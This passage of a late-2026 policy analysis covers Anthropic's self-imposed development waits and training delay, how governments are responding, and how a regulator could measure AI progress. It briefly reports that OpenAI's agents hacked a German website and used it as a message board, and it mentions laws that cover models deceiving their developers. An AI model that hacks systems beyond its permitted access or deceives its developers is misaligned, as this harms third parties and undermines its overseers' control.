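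Anthropic says it has met even that threshold. On November 10, a few days after Cotra had reached the same conclusion, it amended its share-sale filing to say so, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The day before, it had said in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading.

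Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow its AI development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to pursue the relevant goals on its public safety roadmap, in areas such as security and alignment, whatever its competitors do.

### Fourteen days

Anthropic has nevertheless called for a slowdown several times. In June it suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on arms control, and said companies would need a credible way to prove they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine. In September Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, partly because progress had sped up drastically since the summer.

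The company's other documents gave sceptics more reasons for doubt. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the share-sale filing as saying that Anthropic would not limit the pace of development on its own, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its own research. A draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers also leaked that month, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

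On November 30 Anthropic did take some steps alone. It had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and it promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next ones. Amodei himself recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The training delay let the company move staff to security, where they fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

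At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 AECI points a year, the fourteen-day wait makes the AI helping its researchers only about one point weaker than it would otherwise be. A wait of 60 to 90 days would make it five to seven points weaker. Any fixed wait would matter more in a take-off, as would the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule.

The training delay is a larger concession. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that six weeks is substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests that a short delay didn't alarm investors, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

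Amodei's proposals for legislation are much tougher than his company's own rules. He wants the government to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has kept up. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him that states should be free to go further than federal law and that AI companies should remain liable for the harm they cause.

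### Can alarm move governments in time?

People who think governments can still act point to what has already happened. Bullock reports that the White House spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI and trying to override state laws, then changed its attitude remarkably after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities in April. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October the White House had set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence. At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report on AI risks and a system for reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It has since given companies until the end of December to hire auditors, and none of these steps needed Congress.

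Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, admit that federal legislation within a few months is unlikely, and they don't trust a capricious White House to prevent a catastrophe. They place the most hope in the states. In November, a report for California's governor recommended powers to cap AI's self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns, and the governor-elect promised to work on its recommendations from January. They also quote the forecaster Nate Silver's "medium-confidence prediction" that one major AI disruption to banking or aviation would quickly change what is politically possible.

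The Cold War offers some support for this. The US and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over missiles in Cuba in October 1962. They agreed on a hotline the following June and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August. But they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, so the crisis helped them finish something they had already begun. The bills of December 2026 could be useful in the same way even if Congress ignores them at first, because officials who need a law quickly will look for an existing draft.

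Others think competition will defeat any attempt to slow down, and the pledge Anthropic dropped is good evidence for this view. Some employees have asked whether the company should stop training better models even if OpenAI carries on, but Amodei has rejected the idea. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that even the company's warnings understate how hard it will be to control the technology.

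Secrecy makes governments less likely to become alarmed in time. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents hacked a German website in May and used it as a message board. Executives reportedly kept the incident quiet for weeks after learning of it, and the public found out in September. Public alarm didn't guarantee action. The Senate was in recess that week, even though the attack on Hugging Face had been public since the summer.

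The record so far supports limited optimism. Frightening events can produce task forces, deadlines and bills within months. But none is yet known to have produced a binding limit on AI development, which would cost companies far more than hiring an auditor.

Forecasts offer little help in judging how likely governance is to act within three years. FutureSearch gave government intervention as one reason for its later dates, but it didn't estimate that delay separately. The AI Futures Project's dates don't account for deliberate slowdowns.

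### What a regulator would need to see

A regulator can't enforce a limit on the rate of progress without a way to measure it. Even with unusual access to Anthropic, METR produced estimates of the speed-up in progress that ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis. If a law limited progress to twice the old rate, a company could cite the analysis that gave 1.1 in its defense, and a court would have trouble rejecting that analysis.

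Inputs are easier to check. Computer logs can show how much compute a company used for training and experiments, although inspectors would still have to decide what counts as safety research. Enforcing the wait in SB 27 would require records of when each model changed and what it worked on. If the state set the wait at 60 days, a company that finished a model on May 1 could use it for AI research from June 30. If the company retrained the model on June 15, the wait would start again and last until August 14. Restarting the wait stops a company from passing off a much-improved model as an old one, but it requires inspectors to detect quite small changes.

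Regulators also need to hear about accidents that hurt nobody. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that state laws generally define a critical safety incident by actual harm, such as death or injury, though they also cover models that deceive their developers. The Great American AI Act would drop the harm requirement but not cover deception. Agents that quietly took over a website might count as an incident under one definition but not the other.

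Redactions are less of a problem for a regulator with legal powers than for the public. Government evaluators working inside companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could see what Anthropic removed from METR's report and use it without asking permission. Staffing also looks manageable. Repeating METR's eleven-week exercise every quarter at five companies would take about eleven full-time people, if the government could find and pay people skilled enough to do it.

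But legislators and voters would still see only the redacted version. If the regulator ordered a company to stop and the company objected, outsiders would have to decide whom to believe without seeing the evidence. They would find it just as hard to check a regulator that did nothing. The difficulty is worse between countries, because Washington would be reluctant to show Chinese inspectors details that Anthropic won't show its American competitors. An agreement with China would probably have to rely on what both sides can verify without reading each other's research, such as a data centre's chip count and electricity use.
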